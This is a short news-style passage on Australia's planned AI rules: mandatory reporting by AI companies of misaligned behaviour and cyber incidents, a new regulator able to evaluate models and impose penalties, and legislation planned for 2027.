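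Australia has gone furthest in promising new rules. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. He also promised a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. They have not published the review's findings, and they plan to introduce the legislation in 2027.
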